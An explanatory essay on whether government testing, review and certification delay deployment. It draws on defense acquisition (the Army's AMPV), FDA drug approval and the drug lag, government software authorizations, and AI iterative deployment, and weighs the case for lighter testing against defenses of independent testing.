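# Does testing stall deployment? The argument for lighter testing in defense, drugs, software and AI

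## The gap between prototype and deployment, and the tests that stand in it

New weapons, medicines and computer systems usually work first on a test range, in a mouse or on a developer's laptop. Many never get further, and others reach their users years after the first convincing demonstration. The prototype-to-deployment gap is the period between a working demonstration and routine use. Government-required tests, reviews and certification take up a good part of it. Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a product meets the conditions for use. People in defense procurement, drug regulation, government software and, more recently, artificial intelligence disagree about whether these requirements cause the gap or mostly expose problems that would have surfaced anyway. Those who blame the requirements want waivers, faster pathways and smaller test offices. Their critics answer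 that users will then encounter the faults.

### The valley of death

The popular name for the gap in defense is the "valley of death". Luckenbaugh (2022), in *Valley of Death Isn't 'That Big of a Problem,' Military Official Says*, explains it as the failure of many technologies to get from prototype to military product because of the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Shaun Morris, the Air Force general in the article, did not accept that explanation. He said that evaluating a prototype takes time, and that the time helps the right technology reach the troops. Halcrow, Winn and Kim, writing about prototyping in 2025, observe that people who invoke the valley frequently blame the officials who buy weapons. *Execution Flexibility and Bridging the Valley of Death*, from George Mason University's Center for Government Contracting, looks instead for budget solutions such as "reprogramming", which means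 moving money that Congress has already granted from one use to another.

In medicine the valley of death comes earlier than in defense. *Re-engineering Translational Sciences*, from the US National Institutes of Health, places it in preclinical research, between basic science and human medicine, where researchers work with cells, animals, tissue samples and computer models, and where most product ideas end. *Translational research*, a feature in *Nature* (Butler, 2008), has "Crossing the valley of death" in its subtitle. An article from Harvard Medical School describes the two sides of the valley as academia and industry, basic and applied science, or the laboratory bench and the patient's bedside, depending on who is speaking. A drug can therefore fail in the valley before any regulator has ruled on it, whereas a weapon that fails there has already worked at least once, so the phrase refers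 to different stages of development in the two fields.

### A weapon: the Army's AMPV

The Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV) went through the standard American acquisition process, and public records give dates for most of the stages it had to pass. It is a tracked carrier for casualties, command posts, mortars and supplies, and the Army wants 2,897 of them to replace its M113s. The program entered development in December 2014 with approval from the defense acquisition executive, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. The contractor, BAE Systems, delivered the first prototype in January 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV) December 2021 Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022).

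Developmental testing began that July. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that contractors and government testers both do this testing, to find and fix faults while the design can still change. In September 2018 soldiers tried the prototypes in a "limited user test". The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)* (2026) reports that the Army's test command and the Pentagon test office both found problems for BAE to correct. The Pentagon office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing independently of the programs.

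Next, in January 2019, the Army Acquisition Executive, the service's senior buyer, authorized low-rate initial production. At this stage the factory builds a limited number of vehicles, partly to check that the production line works and partly to supply the remaining tests. That number can still be large. The Pentagon had already raised the AMPV's low-rate quantity from 289 to 551, about a fifth of the planned fleet, after an urgent request from the Army in Europe.

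Those vehicles had to go through two more kinds of test before full-rate production, when the government buys at the pace that makes economic sense for the factory. The first was live-fire testing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, testers must fire likely enemy munitions at the vehicle while it carries the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat, and give most weight to what would happen to the people inside. The Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement by certifying to Congress that the testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The AMPV did not get a waiver, and the Army ran 35 live-fire events on complete vehicles between May 2021 and May 2022, according to DOT&E's *Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)*.

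Operational testing came next, in which typical users operate the system under realistic conditions. In July 2022 soldiers from an armored brigade ran missions against an opposing force that was practicing electronic and cyber warfare. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director of the Pentagon test office must approve the test plan in writing beforehand, the contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, and a computer simulation alone does not count. Afterwards the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department may not make the final decision to go beyond low-rate production until both have the report.

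The director has no vote in that decision, though. The law requires a report, but the report does not have to be favorable. The Army Acquisition Executive again made the decision for the AMPV, and the January 2023 report helped, since DOT&E judged the vehicle operationally effective. The full-rate decision followed in June 2023. By then a brigade at Fort Stewart, Georgia, had had its full set of vehicles for three months, because the statute holds back full-rate production but does not stop troops from using vehicles from the low-rate batch.

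The AMPV took a little over six years to go from first prototype to first equipped unit, and eight from the start of development. That is quick compared with the average of more than 12 years that major programs take to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Changes to the vehicle can also send it back to testing. When the Army wanted to replace the existing track with a rubber one, it planned another round of live-fire tests before deciding whether to put the new track into production, according to a later DOT&E article.

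Other weapons face fewer requirements before deployment. The middle-tier pathway, which is for rapid prototyping and fielding, has fewer required steps and an intended limit of five years. PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* gives the text of a December 2025 law that exempts new software programs, and any others the Secretary designates, from initial operational testing. The Pentagon test office keeps its access to the raw data.

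The officials who make these decisions are changing too. The Pentagon is grouping related programs under "portfolio acquisition executives", each the single accountable official for a portfolio, according to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026). The Air Force gave its executives the new title in July 2026, in a memorandum that also delegated the authority to make milestone decisions, according to *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (AFACPO, 2026), a notice to acquisition staff.

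### A drug: an ordinary pill

A drug's prototype is a compound that has worked as intended in cells and animals. Before a company tests a new blood pressure pill in people, for example, it sends its laboratory results and a plan for the first trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. The trial can start after 30 days if the FDA does not object and an ethics board agrees.

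Human testing then normally runs in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers, mostly healthy, take the pill so that researchers can learn how the body handles it and which doses are safe. In phase 2, researchers give the pill to patients, perhaps a few hundred, and look for signs that it works and at what dose. In phase 3, which is the expensive part, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the pill or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment, and record what happens to them. The FDA can halt a trial at any point, but the company decides whether to pay for the next phase, so a drug's development can end even if the FDA has refused nothing.

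If the results hold up, the company applies for approval. FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists review the data, inspectors may visit the factory, and the agency sometimes asks a panel of outside experts for a nonbinding vote. A senior official in the FDA's drug center then either approves the pill or sends the company a letter listing what is missing. Under US law, the drug must have a well-defined benefit that is commensurate with its risks, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020). The paper also found that review took less than one of the roughly eight years between the first authorized human trial and approval.

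Unlike the Pentagon test office, the FDA can thus refuse approval. But it does not run the pivotal trials. The company produces the evidence and the agency judges it, so an argument about "the FDA process" can be about either step. Even after approval, insurers must agree to pay for the drug and doctors must choose to prescribe it, and no regulator controls those decisions.

### Government software: a claims website

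Suppose a federal agency builds a website where veterans file claims for benefits. Developers test the code as they write it, and claims staff try out the result. These steps roughly correspond to developmental and operational testing of a weapon. The site also needs a security authorization, called an "authority to operate" (ATO), before it may handle real records.

The agency first rates how much harm a leak, a corrupted record or an outage would do. That rating determines which safeguards the site must have, from a government-wide catalog kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The developers install and document the safeguards, and an assessor checks whether they work and writes up the weaknesses. Finally, an authorizing official, a senior manager who accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, decides whether to sign. Often the signature comes with a dated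 list of repairs, so the site can open while the team makes them. The military has its own version of the process, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists a faster ATO among the aims of recent defense legislation.

The authorization covers the system as it stood when the official signed. Later updates go through change approval, usually before a board with members from operations, security and the office that owns the site. The board checks whether the update could break the service and whether it changes the risk enough to need a new assessment. A routine patch may have standing permission, while a new login system may have to go back to the authorizing official. For a team that wants to release every week, change approval can matter more than the original authorization because the team faces it repeatedly.

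### Four kinds of waiting

When someone says a product spent four years in testing, those years may include several different things, each with its own remedy.

Some of the time goes into producing the evidence. Patients have to take a blood pressure pill for months before anyone can see whether it prevents strokes, and a vehicle has to cover the miles before anyone knows how often it breaks down. Part of this time may be avoidable. Test-conduct delay is delay that comes from the test itself, such as a missing range, target or test unit. It is easy to confuse with late delivery by the manufacturer. BAE was six to eight months late delivering the vehicles that the AMPV's testers needed, and on a calendar that looks like a slow test.

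Review time is separate from testing time and runs from the day an authority has the evidence to the day it decides. More reviewers can shorten the review, but not a two-year trial.

Fault-discovery delay is the time a developer spends fixing a fault that a test revealed. Much of the dispute is about whether the test causes this delay. One view is that it doesn't, because the fault was already there. But an official may also insist on repairing something that users would gladly have tolerated, and then the requirement does cause delay.

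Last, a finished and approved product can wait for money or a buyer. Governments plan military budgets long before they spend the money, so a prototype that succeeds at the wrong time has no line in the budget. An approved drug can likewise wait for insurance coverage.

A single entry in a schedule can cover all four without showing them separately. In an invented example, a company has demonstrated a small radar that detects drones, and the Army opens a 30-month test phase. The numbers in this example are also invented and are no guide to the proportions in real programs.

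| Months | What happens | Kind of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Engineers and soldiers run the planned trials at the company's site | Producing the evidence |
| 6–9 | The radar sits in storage until the only range with suitable target drones is free | Producing the evidence (test-conduct delay) |
| 10–11 | The range trials show that the radar loses its targets in heavy rain | Producing the evidence |
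| 12–18 | The company redesigns the antenna and its software | Fixing a fault (fault-discovery delay) |
| 19–20 | Soldiers repeat the range trials, and the radar passes | Producing the evidence |
| 21–22 | The responsible official studies the report and approves the radar | Waiting for a decision (review time) |
| 23–30 | The budget has no money for it until next year; soldiers keep the trial sets for "extended evaluation" | Waiting for money |

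The company is right that testing took two and a half years. But an instant decision would have saved two months, and a second test range would have saved four. Dropping the trials would have saved the 13 months of gathering evidence. It would also have saved the seven months of repairs, because nobody would have known that rain was a problem until the radar failed in a storm. None of these changes would have shortened the final eight-month wait. Budgets are set on a fixed schedule, so earlier approval might only have made that wait longer.

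### Fixing things after release

The main alternative to testing everything beforehand is field-data iteration, in which developers release a product early, collect data from its use and correct it with updates. GAO found that leading companies use a form of this. They start with a "minimum viable product", which has just enough capability for customers to find it worth having, and improve it in successive rounds. A cautious developer can combine this with staged release, starting with a small group of users and adding more only if the data stay good.

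Early users receive the product along with its faults. An affected third party is someone who is exposed to a product's failures but neither chose it nor gains from it, such as a family living beside a range where a new missile goes off course.

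## The argument that testing and review stall deployment

The case for lighter testing grew up separately in several fields. Economists and pharmacologists made it about drugs in the 1970s, Pentagon officials make it about weapons, and technology companies make it about software and AI. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Useful prototypes exist.
2. Many of them reach users years late, or never.
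3. Testing, review and certification are what holds them up.
4. Waiting for these products costs more than their failures would.
5. Developers learn more from a product in use than from tests before release.
6. So governments should cut the requirements, and developers should release products earlier and fix the faults in the field.

The sixth line is the conclusion. Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical, although people first have to agree on what "useful" means. Premise 4 mixes fact with value. Researchers can estimate how many people die waiting for a drug and how many die from a bad one, but no measurement can settle whether a death from a drug the government approved is worse than a death the government failed to prevent.

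### Useful products exist, and they stall

Nobody can observe what good an unreleased product would have done, so critics of the FDA looked at Britain, where doctors were already prescribing drugs that Americans could not buy. The two countries' rules had diverged in 1962, when Congress tightened US drug law in response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. Until then, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The new law also required proof from controlled trials that the drug worked.

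Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States, according to Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973). Because that count does not show whether Americans missed anything valuable, Wardell, a pharmacologist, also reviewed the medical evidence and surveyed doctors in both countries. Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that the British doctors considered the drugs important and that most of the American doctors had never heard of them.

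This delay, which critics called the "drug lag", persisted. *The drug lag*, a survey of new drugs from 1977 through 1987, found that Britain was still ahead of the United States by an average of 1.9 years, and by 3.2 years for heart drugs. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, cites a study of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986. It found that 72 percent of them had been available to patients abroad first, by an average of 5.5 years.

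Some of the missing drugs were less of a loss than they seemed. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that a critic of the law name one significant drug that Americans lacked. One candidate was practolol, a heart drug that some asthma patients could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. But practolol also led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain between 1969 and 1975, according to a table of drug accidents in Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985). The lag has since reversed. In *Review times for new drugs and submission delays*, Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues (2026) compared the FDA with four foreign regulators for 2014 to 2022 and found that new drugs now reach the United States sooner.

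Weapons don't allow this comparison, because a radar still in development isn't already in use in another country. Advocates point instead to the long record of slow programs. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations mentions a "litany of commissions and reports" that found the Pentagon's system too slow and too bureaucratic. For AI, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", especially by large, established organizations, rather than a shortage of models or tools.

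### Testing and review as the cause

The best-known attempt to attribute the delay to regulation is Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after. Peltzman modeled the number of new drugs as a response to growth in demand for medicines, found that the relationship changed when the law came in, and attributed the drop to the law.

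One objection is that the decline began before the law took effect and also occurred in other countries. Peltzman's model allowed for the earlier decline, but he still attributed the whole later slowdown to regulation. Gieringer, who shared his view of the FDA, thought this went too far, because drug companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Still, Gieringer reports that economists generally found some harmful effect on drug development, and one study of the 1970s put the reduction in new drugs at 60 percent.

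Seidman also gives more direct evidence. The reports that one company, Parke-Davis, submitted for new products grew from 27 pages in 1938 to 430 in 1958, 12,370 in 1962 and about 72,000 in 1968. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official could block heart drugs and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Its managers eventually accepted that there was a lag, and in 1974 the head of its drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials. This is a very clear case of review causing delay, though it concerns one official and one class of drugs.

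A more recent study isolates review time, the part of the process that the FDA controls. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, asked whether companies avoid diseases for which the FDA is slow. They took the drugs that the agency approved between 1999 and 2005, worked out the average review time for each of about 200 disease categories, and then counted the drugs that companies had in development in each category in 2006. The central equation is

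number of drugs in development = α + β × ln(review time) + controls,

where the controls include how much death and illness the disease causes and, in some versions, drug prices. The estimate of β is about −6.4. The average review took 466 days and the average category had between nine and ten drugs in development, so about 78 more days of review went with one fewer drug. The paper rounds this to three months. It also says that doubling the review time goes with about six fewer drugs, which is too many: 6.4 times the natural logarithm of 2 is about 4.4.

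This is a correlation, and difficult diseases could explain it by both discouraging companies and giving reviewers more to check. Chorniy and colleagues tried to allow for this by including the page length of the FDA's reviews as a rough measure of complexity, and the result held. They also cite earlier research which found that the FDA's neurology division took nearly 600 days per approval and its oncology division under 200, and which attributed much of the gap to productivity. Even so, they write that the finding alone "does not constitute a policy recommendation". A year later, *FDA Drug Review Reforms* (Chorniy, Blair and Bailey, 2020), which two of them co-wrote, states outright that companies respond to the delay by bringing fewer drugs to market. It gives 466 days as the current average, although that figure comes from drugs approved by 2005.

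Critics of defense testing usually say that testers ask for more without weighing the time and money it takes. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reports that program officials and the services' own testers supported the mission of the Pentagon test office, but often thought the time and money spent on satisfying it "ill-advised". A 2015 proposal in Congress sought to make the office consider cost and schedule before requiring more realistic tests. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that opposed the proposal, attributes much of the wording to industry. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a May 2025 order to shrink the office, calling some of its work "redundant" and a drag on getting the best systems to troops. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, was milder in Air & Space Forces Magazine's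 *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), saying that the office adds value but is "burdensome" and has grown in scope.

The people who hold these opinions have to deal with the testers, and may well be right about particular demands. But their opinions are weaker evidence than the drug studies, because they don't include measurements of how long programs waited. When the Pentagon asked Congress to narrow the test office's authority in the 1990s, GAO objected that the changes addressed "perceived rather than documented problems". GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) later reported few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule.

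Even official advocates of faster AI deployment attribute delays only partly to regulation. The Action Plan lists a complex regulatory landscape among the reasons that sectors such as healthcare are slow to adopt AI, along with distrust or poor understanding of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governing it and limiting its risks. Only the first is a complaint about too many requirements.

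### The cost of waiting against the cost of failure

Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law caused a net loss of $250–350 million a year. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before the law, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors found out. He found little difference between demand shortly after a drug's introduction and demand four years later, which suggested that the law had little waste to prevent. He put the gain from preventing it at about $100 million a year, and the losses at $300–400 million a year from fewer new drugs and less information about them, plus $50 million a year because existing drugs faced less competition.

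The calculation measures the value of drugs by what doctors prescribe. Peltzman told the Senate hearing that if a drug is a real advance, somebody ought to be buying it. Nelson replied with the example of a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts thought they should hardly have prescribed it at all. Gieringer, on the other side of the debate from Nelson, raised the same problem when he noted that worthless patent medicines used to sell extremely well.

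Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He thought the law had not yet prevented many disasters or held back any extraordinary drug, but suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner. An FDA witness objected to putting any price on such harm, and gave the example of a baby with missing limbs.

Gieringer tried to avoid the question by comparing deaths from delay with deaths from unsafe drugs. From mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts, he estimated that new drugs had lowered the annual US death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. If drugs lower the death rate a little further every year, a country that gets them a year late is always one year's improvement behind. Gieringer estimated that a one-year delay causes 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. He compared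 this with three large drug disasters of the 1960s, all abroad, each of which might have caused as many as 10,000 casualties had it happened in the United States.

The estimate assumes that a delay in approval pushes back all later benefits by the same amount, and Gieringer admits that this may overstate the harm. Blood pressure drugs, for example, went underused for years after approval until public campaigns promoted them. Also, most of the lives in his figures were saved by drugs from before 1962, when approval was quick. His most concrete case is timolol, which the FDA approved in 1981 for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a study had shown that it worked. The agency itself estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, which implies that roughly 4,000 to 5,800 were lost in those seven months. Some of those patients could have taken a similar drug already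 on the market, though doctors were reluctant to prescribe it for a use the FDA had not approved.

Critics say the FDA tolerates these losses because its officials can make two kinds of mistake and only one has visible victims. Patients injured by a harmful drug that the agency approved can be identified, and they can go to the press or sue. When the agency delays a good drug, a man may die of a heart attack that the drug would have prevented, but men died of heart attacks before the drug existed, so neither his family nor his doctor connects the death with the FDA. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said that Congress had held too many hearings on approvals to count and that he could not find one about a failure to approve. On this account, an official who wants to avoid trouble will ask for another study.

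This is a good reason to expect too much caution, but we can't tell from it how much. Companies push the other way, since they are in constant contact with the agency and want their drugs approved. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that industry's pressure was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups. The victims of delay are also sometimes visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" By then the agency had approved the AIDS drug AZT in record time despite its toxicity. Supporters of faster review can also cite a later cost-benefit study, which Marginal Revolution's *PDUFA* praises for finding large gains to patients.

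In defense, delay gives rivals time to advance. The Pentagon, renamed the Department of War, issued its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* in November 2025. The strategy's first goal is to field technology faster than adversaries do, and it calls for a "mandate to accept more risk". Hegseth argues that buying a less polished weapon is risky, but sending soldiers to fight without it is riskier. He calls an 85 percent solution today "infinitely better than an unachievable 100 percent solution". In January 2026 he applied the same reasoning to military AI, calling barriers in test and evaluation "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

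The comparison is persuasive if the missing 15 percent is range or comfort, but much less so if it is the weapon's ability to fire. Without a test, the buyer may not know which is missing.

### Learning from use

Thalidomide is a surprisingly good example for advocates of lighter testing. The FDA kept it off the American market because a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, thought the company had tested it inadequately. But more laboratory work might not have found the problem. Gieringer notes that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show it, including those with the most common laboratory species. Use by pregnant women in other countries revealed the danger, and Gieringer concludes that if those countries had been as cautious as the United States, the disaster might have happened in the United States instead. He is probably right about the limits of animal tests, but the use that revealed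 the danger also harmed thousands of children.

Data collected after a product is released help only if someone acts on them. In the 1960s an unusually concentrated asthma inhaler killed an estimated 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, mostly through overuse that no clinical trial would have shown. Researchers had linked deaths to the drug by 1964, but the first public warnings came three years later.

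In software, the argument is that small, frequent releases are safer than large ones. If a team releases a year's 200 changes together and the program crashes, any one of them, or a combination, could be the cause. A team that releases one change at a time can usually trace a crash to the latest change and withdraw it within minutes. It also learns early if users dislike a feature, before building on it. A long approval for every release leads developers to save up changes into larger, riskier batches. The Pentagon has accepted much of this reasoning, and in March 2025 Hegseth made a dedicated software pathway the preferred route for buying software. Frequent release still involves testing, however, and the Pentagon's strategy proposes more automated tests so that developers can check software continually.

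AI companies have turned the same idea into a doctrine called "iterative deployment". Its main advocate is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2019 the company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now says that worry was misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he calls "one of the most important things we've figured out".

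The doctrine makes two claims. The first is that developers learn things from release that they cannot learn from research. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that after the company gave outside developers access to its models in 2020, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and the company found gaps in its existing tests. The second claim, made in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, is that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* combines the two claims and argues that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, which would make early release itself a safety measure.

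That works best if the current system cannot do much damage while people learn from it. OpenAI itself argues for gradual release on the condition that society can adapt "while the stakes are relatively low". Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that AI around today's capability levels "should diffuse everywhere", which leaves open what should happen with stronger systems. Iterative deployment also doesn't have to be fast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, replied that the cautious, gradual release of GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment.

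### From the premises to lighter requirements

People who accept these premises disagree about how much testing to cut. Peltzman wanted to repeal the 1962 law. Wardell would have kept a regulator but relied less on a single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring after release, as Chorniy, Blair and Bailey also propose. Gieringer wanted the FDA to stop forbidding drugs and instead make sure patients knew the risks.

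Hegseth told defense executives that the Pentagon would be open to "buying the 85% solution" and improving it with them over time, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster in speech* (2025). The Action Plan calls for a "try-first" culture for AI in American industry, with regulatory sandboxes where companies can deploy and test tools quickly if they share the results. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* links this to "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should not need approval to try something new. Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* argues that agencies such as the FDA need experiments outside the existing rules to learn how to regulate AI-designed drugs. The plan also asks for more AI evaluations and places to run them.

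All of these proposals need premise 3. Let T be the number of months by which users would get the product sooner if the government dropped a requirement, and C the cost of each month of waiting. Let L be the value of what developers would learn from the earlier use, and H the harm from faults that the requirement would have caught. Dropping the requirement is worthwhile only if

T × C + L > H.

Now suppose that premise 3 is false and the product is waiting for something else, such as money. Then dropping the requirement gets the product to users no sooner, so T is zero and nothing is saved. Nobody learns anything earlier either, so L is also zero and only H is left. Even if C is so large that thousands of people die every month for want of the product, dropping the requirement will not help them. Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 can all be true in this case.

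It is also easy to overestimate T by mistaking it for the length of the test. In the hypothetical radar example, an instant review might only have lengthened the wait for money, and skipping the repairs would have given soldiers a radar that fails in the rain.

T can even be negative. If a hospital is delaying an AI tool because its doctors don't trust it, which is one of the Action Plan's explanations, removing the evaluation could lengthen the delay.

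## Two replies: tests reveal the faults that cause delay, and tests can be made faster

Opponents of lighter testing usually make one of two arguments. Some say that tests only reveal faults that would have delayed the product anyway. Others agree that testing wastes time but blame the way governments organize it. Both groups defend testing, but they call for different remedies. The first argument implies that programs need better planning and can keep their tests as they are, while the second implies that the tests have to change too.

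### The tester as messenger

Thomas Christie ran the Pentagon test office in the early 2000s. In *Testers shouldn't be blamed for Defense program setbacks*, an article from about 2002, he listed three aircraft that were taking decades. The Army had started the Comanche helicopter in 1981, spent over $5 billion on it, and was still at least seven years from fielding it. The V-22 Osprey, begun the same year, had cost at least $11 billion. The F-22 fighter had taken more than 15 years and $27 billion.

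A critic of testing could use the same list. But Christie cited a 1990 panel of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. The panel found that program after program had entered full-scale development too early because officials had underestimated the technical difficulties. The problems then surfaced, mostly in developmental testing, and delayed the programs. Officials blamed the testers, whom Christie calls "the messenger of bad tidings". He later wrote in *Developing, Buying and Fielding Superior Weapon Systems* (2011) that the process set out in the Pentagon's own directives was "fundamentally sound".

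On this account, the delay begins years before the test, when someone promises a schedule that leaves no time for failure. GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing, which calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", describes much the same sequence. Programs start with optimistic assumptions about test results, and when the tests turn up faults, costs rise and schedules slip. The Pentagon and the Navy nevertheless complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. The complaint was odd, because the defense secretary had ordered cuts to the Pentagon's test office in May 2025. GAO replied that it had not meant to blame testing, and clarified that the delays have several causes, including technical problems that programs discover late.

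Ignoring a test result doesn't remove the fault. O'Toole (2021), then acting director of the Pentagon test office, gave a Senate subcommittee the example of an upgrade to the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle. Developmental tests produced signs that the vehicle was overcharging its turret batteries, but the Army did not treat this as a fault and moved on. During operational testing, the batteries released toxic fumes into the crew compartments, exposing soldiers. The Army still had to fix the fault, and O'Toole argues more generally that repairs become slower and more expensive as a design matures.

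Cutting tests can lengthen development. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) examined recent American programs for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. To save time, these programs skipped step-by-step testing of components and subsystems and went straight to flights of complete weapons. Most of those flights failed. Some would probably have failed under any plan, because ground facilities cannot fully reproduce hypersonic flight. But when a complete weapon fails, engineers have to work out which of several new materials or controls was responsible, and they might have found the fault earlier by testing the parts separately.

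This affects T, the number of months that users would gain if the government dropped a requirement. Without the test, they get the product sooner. But if it has a serious fault, they get a working version no sooner than they would have with the test, and perhaps later, because the factory may have built hundreds that need repair before anyone finds the fault.

The argument that tests only reveal the faults that cause delay does not apply to time spent waiting for a test range or a signature. Christie and O'Toole both ran the test office, so they had an interest in defending it, but GAO had no such interest and gives a similar account.

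### Why testers should be independent

Test results are useful only if they are accurate. The people who run a weapons program gain from a good result, since it brings production money and helps their careers. This can distort a test even if they are honest. Someone has to decide how skilled the crew should be, how hard the simulated enemy should fight and whether a misfire counts as a failure, and an office that wants a pass can make each decision slightly in its own favor.

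Senator William Roth made this case at a hearing in June 1983. In his opening statement, which the procurement blog Acquisition Talk reproduces, he said that contractors' employees performed some of the operational tests. They were often skilled technicians, unlike the typical soldier, and their jobs depended on production going ahead. Military and civilian Pentagon staff had their reputations at stake, and the money for operational tests came through the official responsible for buying weapons. Roth thought haste had many benefits as long as somebody independent checked the result.

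GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, testimony from the same month, supported him. GAO was concerned that decision-makers were giving test results too little weight because of pressures such as a program's national priority and the influence of special interests. The Pentagon's summaries to Congress sometimes left out test results, conclusions and weaknesses.

Congress created the Pentagon test office that September over "vehement objections" from the Pentagon's leaders and the defense industry, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*. Members of both parties supported the reform, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation. Its paper *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, by Foelber and Hamm, called the reform long overdue. The law, *10 USC 139*, made the director independent of the Pentagon's chief buyer and let him take his views to the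 Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The office has had to defend its existence since. In December 1995 a congressional committee was considering abolishing it, and one of the law's authors told the Senate that soldiers' lives were at stake, according to the Congressional Record (1995).

The 1962 drug law handled the same conflict of interest differently. It let companies run their own trials but made the FDA the judge of whether a drug worked. A company can still choose a trial that favors its drug, but a controlled trial limits how much it can exaggerate the benefits, because if patients on a placebo recover just as often, the company cannot credit the drug.

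Independent testers can have a bias of their own. A tester who faces no consequences for delay has little reason to stop asking for more evidence. Program officials complained to GAO about this in the 1990s, and economists say the same about the FDA. The independence argument is a good reason to keep a program office from grading itself, but we can't use it to decide how much testing is enough.

### Starting tests earlier and sharing them

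Government Executive's *Weapons Watchdog* (2004) reports that Christie wanted testers to work more closely with program managers and engineers so that weapons would reach troops faster. He warned testers that they would become irrelevant if they didn't adapt.

According to GAO's 2025 report, the Pentagon traditionally starts testing a weapon after it has settled enough of the requirements and design, when changes are already expensive. GAO used its research on leading companies to identify four practices that would change this.

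One way to make tests faster is to involve testers while a program is still deciding what to buy and how, so that they can make sure the contract gives them the data and models they will need. GAO examined eight weapons programs, and officials from nearly half said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for developing and buying the weapon. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from the contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. That delay did not come from a fault in the weapon, so the argument that tests merely reveal such faults does not excuse it.

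Iterative testing means testing a partial version, correcting it and testing again, with developmental and operational testers sharing test events and data. It works only if engineers get the results quickly. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had historically not shared their findings until the final report was signed, which delayed the start of work on fixes.

GAO also recommends digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product that change as new data come in from the real one. A related tool, the digital thread, gives everyone working on the product the same current information. Testers can try far more conditions on a virtual copy than on a range. The Army's test command already models its vehicle ranges digitally and can simulate weather that is absent on the day of a test. But none of the eight programs had considered using digital twins to support iterative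 testing.

Finally, users should give feedback throughout testing. GAO wants a written agreement with users on how they will do this, so that program officials don't find out at the end that they have built something soldiers don't need.

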